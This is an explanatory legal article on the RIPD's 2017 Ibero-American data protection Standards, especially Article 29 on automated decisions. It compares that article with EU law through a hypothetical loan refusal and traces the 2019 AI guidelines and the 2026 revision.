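# The 2017 Ibero-American Standards for Personal Data Protection and automated decisions

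## What are the 2017 Standards, and what legal force do they have?

The Standards for Personal Data Protection for Ibero-American States are a model for data protection laws, which govern what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people. The Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos (RIPD), a network of data protection authorities from Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra, approved them in Santiago de Chile on 20 June 2017. Article 29, one of 45 articles, sets out a right not to be subject to significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing, such as a loan refusal issued by a scoring program. The Standards are guidance for legislators and are not binding by themselves. A person can invoke the rights in them only once a national law grants those rights. The RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026)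 replaced the Standards on 26 May 2026.

### Basic concepts

Most of the vocabulary comes from Article 2 of the RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2017). The data subject (*titular* in Spanish, literally "holder") is the natural person the data are about. For example, a patient is the data subject of her hospital file, regardless of who wrote it or where it is stored.

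The controller (*responsable*) is the person, company or public body that determines, alone or with others, the purposes, means and scope of the processing. In the patient's case, this is the hospital. If the hospital pays a cloud company to store its files, the hospital remains the controller and the cloud company is a processor (*encargado*), which handles the data on the hospital's behalf. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, on paper or by computer, from collecting to consulting them.

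Most Latin American data protection laws contain four rights that lawyers call the ARCO rights, after the Spanish initials for access, rectification, cancellation and objection. Suppose a credit bureau lists a man as owing a debt that he has already paid. He can ask the bureau to show him the entry (access), correct it (rectification) or delete it (cancellation). If the bureau also uses his address to send him advertising, he can object, and under Article 28 of the Standards the bureau must then stop using it for that purpose. The Standards add a fifth right, portability, which lets people take a usable electronic copy of their data to another provider.

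Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. A car insurer profiles a driver when its software uses a phone's record of her speed and braking to estimate how likely she is to have an accident. The 2017 text uses the term without defining it. *RIPD Advances Regional Data Privacy Agenda* (2026), by the Argentine law firm Marval, lists profiling among the definitions that the network added in 2026.

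An automated individual decision is a decision about a particular person made by automated processing. An online lender makes one when its software refuses a loan application that no employee reviews. Profiling can happen without such a decision. For example, an insurer profiles a driver when its software scores her, but the decision is not automated if an employee weighs that score with other facts before setting her premium.

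### The network

The RIPD began at a meeting of representatives of 14 countries in La Antigua, Guatemala, in the first week of June 2003. The Spanish data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), initiated the network, according to *Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos*, a presentation by Muñoz del Arco, an official in its international relations division. That November, the Ibero-American heads of state and government gave the network their political support in the final declaration of their summit in Santa Cruz de la Sierra, Bolivia.

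The network's members are mostly data protection authorities, which supervise compliance with data protection law. Aguiar's *International cooperation in data protection* listed twelve member countries in about 2022: Andorra, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Panama, Peru, Portugal, Spain and Uruguay. Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay and several other countries had observers, as did the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States (OAS). Brazil, the region's most populous country, was not a member when the network approved the Standards, because its authority joined in 2021. Civil society organisations gained a formal place only in 2018, after a public campaign.

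The network's members elect a presidency every two years and make decisions in closed session, while the AEPD serves as permanent secretariat. According to the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide body of data protection authorities, the network at first mainly promoted new laws and institutions. As these spread, it gave more weight to cooperation among the authorities. In a memorandum with its Mexican counterpart, the AEPD (2020) described the RIPD as a forum for exchanging information, experience and knowledge. The network can draft, recommend and persuade, but it cannot pass a statute for a member's country.

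### Why the region wanted a common model

Ten countries in the region had data protection laws before 2016, and others had none. The preamble to the Standards acknowledges both these gaps and the lack of harmony among the existing laws. According to Muñoz del Arco, the region's first laws, from 2000 onwards, drew on Spain's data protection act of 1999, which had put a 1995 EU directive into Spanish law. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 to replace the directive, so laws based on the directive followed a model that the EU was about to abandon.

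Trade was another motive. When a retailer in Peru sends customer records to a call centre in Colombia, it must follow both countries' rules, and differences between them add costs and uncertainty. The preamble links a uniform and high level of protection to the free movement of data within the region and to trade with other economies.

Europe mattered most among those other economies because of its rules on exporting data. The European Commission can decide that a country outside the EU protects personal data adequately, and companies may then send data there from the EU without additional safeguards. Argentina obtained such a decision in 2003 and Uruguay in 2012. No other Latin American country had one when the RIPD approved the Standards. According to Aguiar, the wish for these decisions is one reason the RIPD encourages its members' countries to legislate. A common model close to EU law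 could help a country obtain a decision but could not guarantee one, because the Commission assesses the country's actual law and practice.

### How the text came about

The RIPD had tried to supply a common model before. At a meeting in Santa Cruz de la Sierra in May 2006, it drew up guidelines for harmonising data protection in the region, which it adopted in 2007. The preamble to the 2017 Standards cites these guidelines as a point of reference.

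The AEPD then coordinated a wider joint proposal by the authorities of almost fifty countries, and an international conference of data protection authorities welcomed it in Madrid on 5 November 2009. Point 18.3 of the AEPD's *Estándares Internacionales sobre Protección de Datos Personales y Privacidad* (2009), or Madrid Standards, already gave people a right to object to decisions with legal effects based solely on automated processing of personal data. The right did not apply if the person had expressly asked for the decision, or if the decision was necessary for a legal relationship with the controller. In the second case, the person had to have a chance to give their view. The RIPD promoted the Madrid Standards in the region from 2010, so its members knew the idea behind Article 29 years before they wrote it.

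Work on the 2017 text started in Santa Marta, Colombia, on 8 June 2016, about six weeks after the EU adopted the GDPR. The members gave the drafting to Mexico's data protection authority at the time, the Instituto Nacional de Transparencia, Acceso a la Información y Protección de Datos Personales (INAI), which then held the network's presidency. The official introduction to the Standards and Muñoz del Arco's timeline both identify INAI as the drafter. INAI presented a preliminary draft in Montevideo in November 2016, and the other members could comment during December.

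The version revised after those comments went to a technical workshop in Cartagena de Indias, Colombia, in May 2017. Representatives of the OAS and the European Data Protection Supervisor (the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions) took part, and the European Commission's unit for international data flows joined by video. The members unanimously approved the resulting text in a closed session in Santiago in June. The final wording was therefore collective, although INAI wrote the first version.

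The RIPD also traces the Standards to a political mandate. On 28 and 29 October 2016, the Ibero-American heads of state and government, meeting in Cartagena, asked the network for a proposal on effective cooperation in data protection and privacy. This request was broader than a model law, and INAI had received its drafting task more than four months earlier, so the request gave political backing to work already in progress. The network then included that work in its "RIPD 2020" strategy, agreed in Montevideo in November 2016, which provided for guidelines that could serve as a yardstick for new laws and for revising old ones.

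### The models and the place of EU law

The introduction to the Standards acknowledges four outside models:

- the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states;
- Convention 108, the Council of Europe's treaty on the automated processing of personal data, with its protocol;
- the privacy framework of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of economies around the Pacific;
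- the GDPR.

The GDPR was the strongest influence on the Standards. Recital 8, one of the 26 introductory statements in the preamble, describes the new EU framework as an "obligatory and decisive reference" for drafting national data protection laws in Ibero-America. The GDPR has direct legal force in Spain and Portugal, as EU member states, but the RIPD had no power to extend it to Mexico or Peru, so "obligatory" here means that a legislator in the region cannot sensibly ignore it. The GDPR was still untested when the recital was written, because it did not apply until May 2018. The RIPD kept the recital almost unchanged in the 2026 Standards.

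In *Principles underpinning privacy and the protection of personal data*, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy compares the Standards with the GDPR, the modernised Convention 108 and four other international texts (Brian Nougrères, 2022). One of the tables shows that all six of the GDPR's grounds for lawfully processing data, including consent, contract and legitimate interest, reappear in Article 11 of the Standards. The drafters followed the GDPR's list and added other grounds, such as a court order and the defence of the data subject's rights before a public authority. They also kept the region's own legal vocabulary, including *titular* and the ARCO rights.

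### What the Standards contain

The text has ten chapters. The first sets out aims, definitions, scope and exceptions, with special rules for children's data and for sensitive data such as health records. The second lists the principles that controllers must follow. The third, which includes Article 29, sets out the rights of data subjects. The fourth covers processors, and the fifth covers transfers of data abroad. The sixth covers preventive measures, including impact assessments, in which a controller studies the risks to data subjects before starting high-risk processing. The last four cover supervisory authorities, complaints and sanctions, compensation, and international cooperation.

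### Legal force

Parts of the Standards are worded like a treaty, but the members of the RIPD approved the text, and no article provides for signature, ratification or entry into force. The preamble opens with "The Ibero-American States" and closes by saying that they "have agreed" to adopt the text. Recital 16 states that national laws "must adopt" the Standards' reference points, and many articles use mandatory language, as in the controller "shall" inform and the data subject "shall have the right". Unlike the Standards, Convention 108 binds the states that join it, and the RIPD recommended in 2007 and 2008 that countries in the region join.

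"Must adopt" in recital 16 is best read as an exhortation, because other passages of the 2017 text describe the Standards as guidance. The preamble calls them *directrices orientadoras*, guidelines meant to help countries without a data protection law write one and the rest modernise theirs. Article 1 says they contain principles and rights that states "may adopt and develop" in national legislation. The 2026 text is plainer about its status. Its first article presents it as guidance for legislators and policymakers, and Marval calls it a "non-binding reference framework".

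Some descriptions of the 2017 Standards overstate their legal force. In a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the law firm Jones Day wrote that they gave Ibero-American countries their first "legal basis" for a common framework. "Template" would have been more accurate. Jones Day also acknowledged that the states are responsible for establishing the local rules.

If the online borrower's country has no law on automated decisions, she cannot go to court and demand a human review under Article 29, because the article gives her no claim against the lender. She may also have no authority to complain to, since the Standards leave the complaints procedure, the sanctions and the right to compensation to national law. If her country does have such a law, she relies on it, subject to the conditions and exceptions its legislature chose. These may differ from the Standards, which allow states to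 limit data protection for reasons that include national security, public health and the public interest.

She may also have rights from other sources. Most constitutions in the region recognise data protection or *habeas data*, a right to see and control information held about oneself. In October 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised informational self-determination, a person's control over their own data, as an autonomous human right. The court held that states must provide suitable, quick, free and effective procedures for exercising it, according to *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana* (Remolina Angarita, 2026), a study for the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), which supports the region's summits. Her claim would rest on the constitution or the American Convention on Human Rights, and a court would still have to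 decide whether such a general right covers a refused loan.

The Standards can therefore influence law only through the people who make or apply it, such as an official drafting a bill, a legislator comparing texts, or an authority looking for a regional consensus. Remolina Angarita writes that the 2017 text has served the member countries as a reference and given them common guidelines. That judgement covers the region as a whole and does not establish that any particular legislature incorporated Article 29 into its law.

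## What does Article 29 say about automated decisions, and how does it differ from EU law?

Article 29 of the 2017 Standards has four paragraphs. Article 29.1 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, and 29.2 lists the exceptions. Article 29.3 provides safeguards when some of those exceptions apply, and 29.4 prohibits discriminatory processing. This wording was the network's model until the 2026 Standards replaced it.

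Article 29 borrows from the right concerning automated decisions in Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive and from its successor, Article 22 of the GDPR. It differs from both in a few places.

| | 1995 directive, Article 15 | GDPR, Article 22 | 2017 Standards, Article 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing covered | Solely automated and meant to evaluate personal aspects | Solely automated, with or without profiling | Solely automated and meant to evaluate or predict personal aspects without human intervention |
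| Effect on the person | Legal or significant | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or significant |
| Exceptions | Contract; a law with safeguards | Necessity for a contract; a law with safeguards; explicit consent | Necessity for a contract; domestic law; demonstrable consent |
| Safeguards in contract and consent cases | In contract cases, measures such as a chance to give one's view, unless the person got what they asked for | At least human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a right to contest | Human intervention, an explanation, a chance to give one's view, and a right to contest |
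| Sensitive traits | No specific rule | Limits on using sensitive data for the decision | Ban on discriminatory effects |

In a hypothetical case, Lucía, a self-employed electrician, asks her bank for a loan to buy a van. The bank's scoring system uses her income, payment history and address to estimate how likely she is to repay, and the result is a refusal. The Standards alone would give her no claim, but her country's legislature has copied Article 29 word for word into its law.

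### The right in Article 29.1

In the simplest version of the case, the system sends the refusal without any employee seeing the application. Article 29.1 applies if the decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for Lucía or significantly affects her. The processing must also be meant to evaluate her personal aspects "without human intervention", or to analyse or predict matters such as her work performance, economic situation, health, sexual preferences, reliability or behaviour. A credit score predicts reliability, so Article 29.1 covers the refusal.

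Lucía had no legal right to the loan, so she would argue that the refusal significantly affects her, because without the van she cannot take on larger jobs. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that the EU right covers. The GDPR requires the effect to be "similarly" significant, meaning comparable in gravity to a legal effect. Article 29.1, like the directive, does not include the word "similarly", so a court could accept a somewhat less serious effect.

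The evaluation requirement matters more. It comes from the directive, which covered only processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". The drafters combined it with a list that closely resembles the GDPR's definition of profiling, although they replaced "personal preferences" with "sexual preferences" and left out location and movements. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, is not limited to profiling. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of speeding fines based purely on camera evidence, which are automated decisions but need not involve any profile of the driver.

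Under Article 29.1 that driver would have a weaker case, because recording one car's speed is closer to establishing a fact than to judging a person, although a lawyer could argue that the camera evaluates "behaviour". A claimant whose benefit a computer stops because a form arrived late would have the same problem. Article 29.1 is therefore narrower than Article 22 for simple rule-based decisions, but the two cover credit scores, job applicant rankings and fraud predictions to much the same extent.

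It is also unclear whether Lucía must do anything to benefit from the right. A "right not to be subject" to a decision could mean that the bank may not make it at all, or that she may object once it has. The GDPR uses the same phrase, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Under Article 29.4 of the Standards, the controller "may not" carry out discriminatory processing. Lucía's right is worded as an individual right rather than a prohibition, which gives the bank some basis for arguing that she had to object first.

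### When an employee approves every output

In the second version of the case, the bank assigns an employee to confirm the system's results. He sees 300 applications a day, spends a few seconds on each and has never changed an outcome. The bank argues that its decisions no longer rest "solely" on automated processing. If the bank is right, Lucía loses the right in Article 29.1 and therefore the safeguards in 29.3.

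The 2017 text contains no test for how much a person must contribute. Its wording gives Lucía one argument, because "without human intervention" describes the evaluation of the person, and the employee becomes involved only after the system has finished evaluating her. She would still have to show that the decision rested solely on that evaluation. Under the EU authorities' guidelines, a controller cannot escape Article 22 through token human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Nothing in the Standards prevents a court in the region from adopting the same reading.

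The 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21) supports it indirectly. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving a negative assessment of her from SCHUFA, a large credit information agency. She asked SCHUFA what the assessment was based on. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

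The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also said SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap, because the agency would fall outside Article 22 and the lender would often lack the information needed to explain the score.

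*SCHUFA* involved two separate companies, so the court did not decide what happens when one bank both runs the system and employs the person who confirms its results. Its reasoning still fits Lucía's case well, because the score determines the outcome whoever confirms it. A court applying a law copied from Article 29 could follow this reasoning but would not have to. The drafters of the 2017 Standards could not have considered the judgment, which came six years later.

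### The contract and consent exceptions

Even if Article 29.1 covers the refusal, the bank can rely on 29.2, which says the right does not apply where the automated processing is necessary for concluding or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller. The bank would cite the number of applications and the cost of employing people to read them. Lucía would answer that banks assessed borrowers long before they had scoring systems, so automation is convenient but not necessary.

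Neither the 2017 text nor the wording of the GDPR settles this dispute. The EU authorities interpret necessity narrowly in their guidelines, so an automated decision is not necessary if the controller has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The directive instead allowed automated decisions in the course of a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if suitable measures protected their interests. Under that rule, the bank could have granted Lucía's loan automatically, but it would have needed safeguards to refuse it automatically.

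The bank could instead rely on her consent, an exception that Article 15 of the directive did not contain. The GDPR requires consent to an automated decision to be explicit, which means an express statement. Article 29.2 of the RIPD's text requires it to be "demonstrable" (*demostrable*), which adds little to the text's general rules. Article 2 already defines consent as free, specific, unequivocal and informed, and Article 12.1 requires the controller to prove beyond doubt that the person gave it, through a declaration or a clear affirmative action.

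Suppose Lucía tapped "Continue" below a notice about automated scoring. The bank could record the tap and present it as a clear affirmative action, but it would be harder to present it as explicit consent. A box beside the words "I agree to an automated decision" would be safer for that purpose. Article 9.1 sets a stricter standard for sensitive data, requiring express written consent when a controller relies on consent to process it, so it is hard to argue that "demonstrable" was meant as another word for "explicit". Under Article 12.2, Lucía may withdraw her consent at any time, free of charge.

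### Human review, an explanation and a challenge

If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, Article 29.3 entitles Lucía to obtain human intervention, receive an explanation of the decision, express her point of view and contest the outcome. She might ask for a review, learn that irregular deposits lowered her score, show that her customers pay her seasonally, and request a new decision. The text does not define human intervention, so a review by the employee who approves everything would satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

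Article 22 of the GDPR requires three of the same safeguards as a minimum but does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but in EU law a recital can guide the interpretation of an article and cannot create an obligation by itself. Lawyers therefore disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The Standards avoid this dispute by including the explanation in their operative text, which in 2017 was a clear advance on the wording of Article 22.

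The Court of Justice has since reduced this difference. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court held that this entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data.

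The explanation must also be intelligible. The court ruled that a company cannot meet its duty by providing a complex formula or a detailed account of every computing step. It may be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, Lucía's bank could tell her that six more months of steady deposits would have led to an approval. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

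Article 29.3 contains none of this detail and has no rule on trade secrets. A bank could tell Lucía that her "risk profile was insufficient" and claim to have explained its decision. The Standards were ahead of EU law in stating the right expressly, but since 2025 EU law has defined much more precisely what an explanation must contain.

### When a statute authorises the scoring

In the third version of the case, the national legislature passes a law that allows banks to decide on loans by automated scoring. Under Article 29.2, the right then no longer applies. Article 29.3 doesn't apply either, because it covers only processing that is necessary for the contractual relationship or to which the data subject has consented. Lucía therefore loses the review, the explanation, the hearing and the challenge.

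The GDPR's list of minimum safeguards, like the safeguards in the Standards, covers only contract and consent cases. When a law authorises the decision instead, Article 22 of the GDPR requires that law to lay down suitable measures to protect the person. The directive had a similar condition, but the Standards have none. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice left the German court to check whether a German provision on scoring authorised such decisions and, if so, whether it met the GDPR's conditions. A judge applying Article 29.2 would only have to make the first check.

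Lucía could still make two arguments. She could claim that Article 29.3 applies because the scoring is necessary for a contractual relationship, even though a statute also permits it. The bank would reply that it relies on the statute alone. She could also invoke Article 6 of the Standards, which requires laws that restrict data protection to be necessary, adequate and proportionate in a democratic society. Article 6 also requires these laws to include safeguards against unlawful or disproportionate access and transfers, but it does not require human review.

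This is the most serious weakness in the 2017 wording. States make many of the automated decisions that matter most to people, such as those on benefits, taxes and policing, and they usually act under a statute. A legislature that copied Article 29 could therefore leave people with the fewest rights against their government.

### The ban on discriminatory effects

Article 29.4's ban on discrimination protects Lucía in all three versions of the case. Article 29.2 suspends only Article 29.1, so the ban still applies when the bank relies on a contract, consent or a statute. The ban covers any automated processing of personal data that has the effect of discriminating on one of the listed grounds, including processing that merely informs an employee, so the decision need not be solely automated.

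The grounds listed in Article 29.4 are racial or ethnic origin; religious, philosophical or moral beliefs; trade union membership; political opinions; health; sex life and sexual orientation; and genetic or biometric data. Article 29.4 concerns the outcome of a decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR deals with similar traits by restricting the data a decision may use. With limited exceptions, an automated decision permitted under Article 22 may not be based on sensitive data.

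Suppose the bank's system contains no data on ethnicity but gives low scores to a district where most residents are Indigenous. Under Article 29.4, Lucía could object to the result even if the bank said it never used a sensitive category. The EU rule may also cover some of these cases, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait can count as sensitive. Under Recital 71, controllers should also prevent discriminatory effects. The Standards turned this part of the recital into an operative rule, as they did with the explanation.

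The list omits sex and age, both of which can influence credit scores. If the system gave women lower scores than men with the same finances, Lucía could not use Article 29.4. She would have to rely on Article 15.2, which treats processing as unfair if it leads to "unjust or arbitrary" discrimination against data subjects. Article 15.2 has no closed list of grounds, but the bank could argue that its distinction is reasonable and therefore not "unjust or arbitrary". The 2017 text does not define discrimination in either article, and it has no rule on who must prove it. The lack of a rule on proof matters in practice because a refused applicant rarely has access to the results of thousands of others.

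### The supporting articles and the gaps around them

Lucía can use these rights only if she knows that the decision was automated. The GDPR requires controllers to tell people about automated decisions of this kind, the logic behind them and their likely consequences. Article 16.2 of the RIPD's text lists the minimum information a controller must provide, including its identity, its purposes and the recipients of the data, but the list does not mention automated decisions. Article 16.1 requires the bank to disclose the "main characteristics" of its processing. Lucía could argue that automated scoring is one of them, but an explicit duty to disclose it would protect her better.

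She could also use Article 25.1, which entitles her to see the personal data that the bank holds about her and to learn the general and specific conditions of the processing. This data should include her score, and access is her best route to an explanation when a statute has removed the one in Article 29.3. However, she cannot use the right to portability to demand the score in a reusable file or take it to another bank, because Article 30.4 excludes information that a controller has inferred or derived, such as profiles.

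If the bank then uses her profile to advertise expensive credit to her, Article 28.1 lets her object to the profiling as well as the advertising. Under the same article, she can also object to other processing if she has a legitimate reason arising from her particular situation. Article 2 does not define profiling, so a national legislature has to decide whether the word in Article 28 covers the same kinds of evaluation that Article 29.1 describes.

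The procedure for exercising rights is also incomplete. Article 32 requires simple, quick and free procedures for the ARCO rights and portability, and leaves the deadlines to national law, but it does not mention Article 29. A bank could therefore have a form for correcting an address but no way to request human review. Lucía could still complain to the supervisory authority or go to court under the general right in Article 43.1.

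Articles 39 and 41 are meant to reduce the risk before anyone applies for a loan. Article 41 requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing. Article 39 requires a data protection officer, who advises the controller and monitors compliance, for high-risk processing and for the regular, systematic observation of people's conduct. A bank that scores every applicant would probably need both an assessment and an officer. The GDPR expressly requires an assessment for systematic and extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions, while the Standards leave national law to specify which processing needs one. Under Article 37.1 of the Standards, national law "may" adopt these preventive measures but does not have to.

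### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus and presented on 19 November 2025, would change several digital laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that controllers may make them only under the existing conditions of contract, law or explicit consent. It would also settle the argument between Lucía and her bank about necessity, because an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

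EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The word "only" would keep the conditions in place, so the change to the contract exception probably matters more in practice. That change would remove the borrower's strongest argument against a bank that automates decisions for convenience.

Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, seem to have accepted only part of the plan. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to abandon the new structure of Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its recital on Article 22 keeps the Commission's point that the fact that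 a human could make a decision does not rule out automating it.

The EU has not adopted the change. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. In June, a joint draft by two parliamentary committees had largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). On 19 November, a coalition was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification, in an appeal published by the French human rights league, *Un an plus tard, une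 large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Article 22 therefore still has the wording it had when the 2017 Standards were drafted.

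## How did the network apply the Standards to AI, and why did it rewrite them in 2026?

On 21 June 2019, two years after adopting the Standards, RIPD members approved two documents on artificial intelligence in Naucalpan, Mexico. The shorter one, the General Recommendations, gives ten pieces of advice to organisations that develop AI products. According to a summary on JD Supra, these include following local law, carrying out an impact assessment, building in privacy and ethics from the design stage, and giving people effective ways to exercise their rights. The longer one, the RIPD's *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos* (2019), or Specific Guidelines, explains how to apply such advice. The network held a public consultation on the Specific Guidelines before approving them.

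### The 2019 guidelines

The Specific Guidelines use the 2017 Standards as the members' common reference and go through the Standards' principles and rights in order. For most of these, the RIPD restates the article and then lists what an organisation should do when it develops or uses AI. It repeats Article 29 almost word for word and still limits the safeguards to contract and consent cases.

The advice that follows goes further than the article. The RIPD advises organisations to guarantee a right to contest an automated decision when the right not to be subject to one does not apply. It also advises them to recognise a right to human intervention whenever they use automated processing, so that the person can receive an explanation and express a view. The RIPD does not limit this advice to contract and consent cases. A tax office that followed it would therefore offer a review of automated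 decisions authorised by statute, although Article 29.3 gives the taxpayer no right to one. Each piece of advice is only a sentence long, so the network may not have meant to extend the article this far.

Under the guidelines, an organisation should explain the basics of how a model works and how it weighs and correlates data, but it does not have to publish or fully explain its algorithms. If someone asks for access to their data, the organisation should disclose the variables and their weights where possible, and the kinds of input and output data. It should also consider letting people check their own profile and the sources behind it. A job applicant could then find out, for example, that a ranking program had counted a year of parental leave as unemployment.

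The 2017 Standards require impact assessments only for high-risk processing, but the RIPD recommended one in 2019 whenever an AI project meets any of three conditions:

- it processes personal data;
- it uses a kind of AI that people could see as particularly intrusive;
- its results could lead to actions or decisions that affect people.

The first condition alone covers every project subject to data protection law. The assessment should examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and evaluate the measures for addressing them. The organisation should check periodically that those measures work and keep records for the supervisory authority.

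The guidelines say that, at the design stage, developers should consider whether a less invasive method would achieve the same goal, and use AI that needs no personal data if they can. Developers should also program the system so that the controller can correct or delete data on request. To detect bias, they should monitor the model constantly and produce statistics on its results. The guidelines warn against arbitrary discrimination based on gender, disability or economic condition, none of which Article 29.4 mentions.

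The RIPD's advice on consent is less strict than the Standards. Article 12.1 requires a declaration or a clear affirmative action, but the RIPD lists tacit consent as an option where national law permits it. Under tacit consent, a person who has seen the privacy notice and does not refuse counts as having agreed, and the organisation needs no record of the agreement. The organisation would struggle to present this as the "demonstrable" consent that Article 29.2 requires.

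### The action on ChatGPT

The network moved from giving advice to coordinating supervision on 8 May 2023, when it announced a joint action on OpenAI's ChatGPT. *RIPD launches coordinated action against ChatGPT*, a news item from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that 16 authorities took part and that this was the network's first coordinated action of this kind. According to DataGuidance's *International* (2023), the authorities' concerns included the legal basis for the processing, data subjects' rights, unauthorised transfers to third parties, weak age controls and doubtful security. *ChatGPT under inspection*, a note from the law firm OlarteMoure, lists the purposes of the processing as another point for review.

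All of these concerns correspond to rules in the 2017 Standards, but that does not prove the authorities relied on the Standards. Most data protection laws contain similar rules, and authorities get their power to investigate companies from national law. The reported concerns did not include automated decisions. A chatbot that answers questions does not normally make decisions about its users, so the case was a poor test of Article 29.

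Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Announced Ibero-American Network coordinated action in investigation into ChatGPT data processing practices* lists the action as "under deliberation" and contains no step after the launch. Individual authorities may have gone further under their own laws.

### The case for a revision

In the study for SEGIB, Remolina Angarita said the Standards urgently needed updating. AI systems that make automated decisions from large volumes of data, and neurotechnologies, which record or alter brain activity, had raised problems that the 2017 text did not foresee. A disclaimer attributes the study's opinions to its author, not to SEGIB or its member countries. Remolina Angarita also warned that new Standards would achieve little unless states also amended their data protection laws or passed their first ones, funded their authorities properly and put the rules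 into practice.

One draft article in the study would require controllers to tell people that they use automation or AI, what information and logic lie behind a decision, and whether a qualified person supervises it. Another would create a "right of explicability", which would let anyone affected by a decision ask for a truthful, complete and understandable explanation of their own case. The organisation would need a responsible person who could start a review. The draft does not limit this right to contract and consent cases, so it would have applied even when a statute authorised the decision.

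Remolina Angarita also proposed a precautionary principle. If it was uncertain whether processing would cause serious and irreversible harm, the controller would have to refrain from it or take protective measures. A further paragraph in Article 29 would have banned several practices taken from Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, including certain kinds of social scoring, predicting crimes solely from a person's profile, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images online, and inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

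The network adopted the revised Standards on 26 May 2026. The preamble cites both 2019 documents and warns that AI systems able to infer, classify, profile or influence people can increase the risks of large-scale processing. Some of the wording probably comes from the study. For example, the revised Standards require "special measures of reinforced responsibility" for children's data, a phrase that also appears in Remolina Angarita's draft. But the network only partly followed the study on automated decisions.

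| | 2017 Standards | Remolina Angarita's proposal | 2026 Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Based solely on automated processing | No change | Based exclusively or essentially on automated processing |
| Exceptions | Contract, domestic law, consent | No change | No change |
| Human review | Undefined "human intervention" | Adds a responsible person who can start a review | By someone able to understand, question and depart from the result |
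| Explanation | Contract and consent cases | Any decision affecting the person | Contract and consent cases, with required content |
| Notice of automated decisions | Not expressly required | Separate article | Express duty in Article 16.2.j |
| Bans modelled on the AI Act | None | Yes | None |
| Precautionary principle | None | Yes | None |

The 2026 text does not explain why the network left out the bans and the precautionary principle. One possible reason is that, under Article 1.3, legislators should avoid duplication between digital laws, and a country could put such bans in a separate AI law. The provision closest to a ban is Article 9.2, which classifies some uses of brain data as high-risk, such as improperly inferring mental states or conducting mass surveillance at work. The network notes that states could prohibit these uses but does not recommend doing so.

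### The new Article 29

The most important change replaced "solely" automated with "exclusively or essentially" automated. The study's draft articles did not include it; they left the first three paragraphs of Article 29 unchanged. The new wording makes it much harder for a controller to avoid the article by adding an employee who approves every result. If a program ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter rejects the bottom 400 without opening their files, the rejections rest essentially on the ranking. Article 29.1 of the RIPD's text also mentions AI systems designed to "recommend", which makes it difficult for the employer to argue that the program only gave advice.

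"Essentially" still has no definition. If the recruiter spends two minutes on each file and overrules the program in one case out of fifty, a court would have to decide how much the ranking mattered. The new wording is close to the test the EU Court of Justice applied in *SCHUFA*, which was whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. But Article 22 of the GDPR still contains the word "solely", so the RIPD's model is now broader than the text of EU law on this point.

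The revision may also extend the article to simple rule-based decisions. The 2017 text covered only processing meant to evaluate or predict personal aspects, so it was doubtful whether it applied to an automatic speeding fine. In the new sentence, the Spanish phrase for "designed to evaluate, classify, recommend, profile, analyse or predict" comes straight after the reference to AI systems. Grammatically, the phrase could describe only those systems or automated processing in general. On the first reading, Article 29.1 now covers all other automated processing that leads to a significant decision, including the fine. On the second, the old limit remains. A legislature that copies the sentence should choose one reading.

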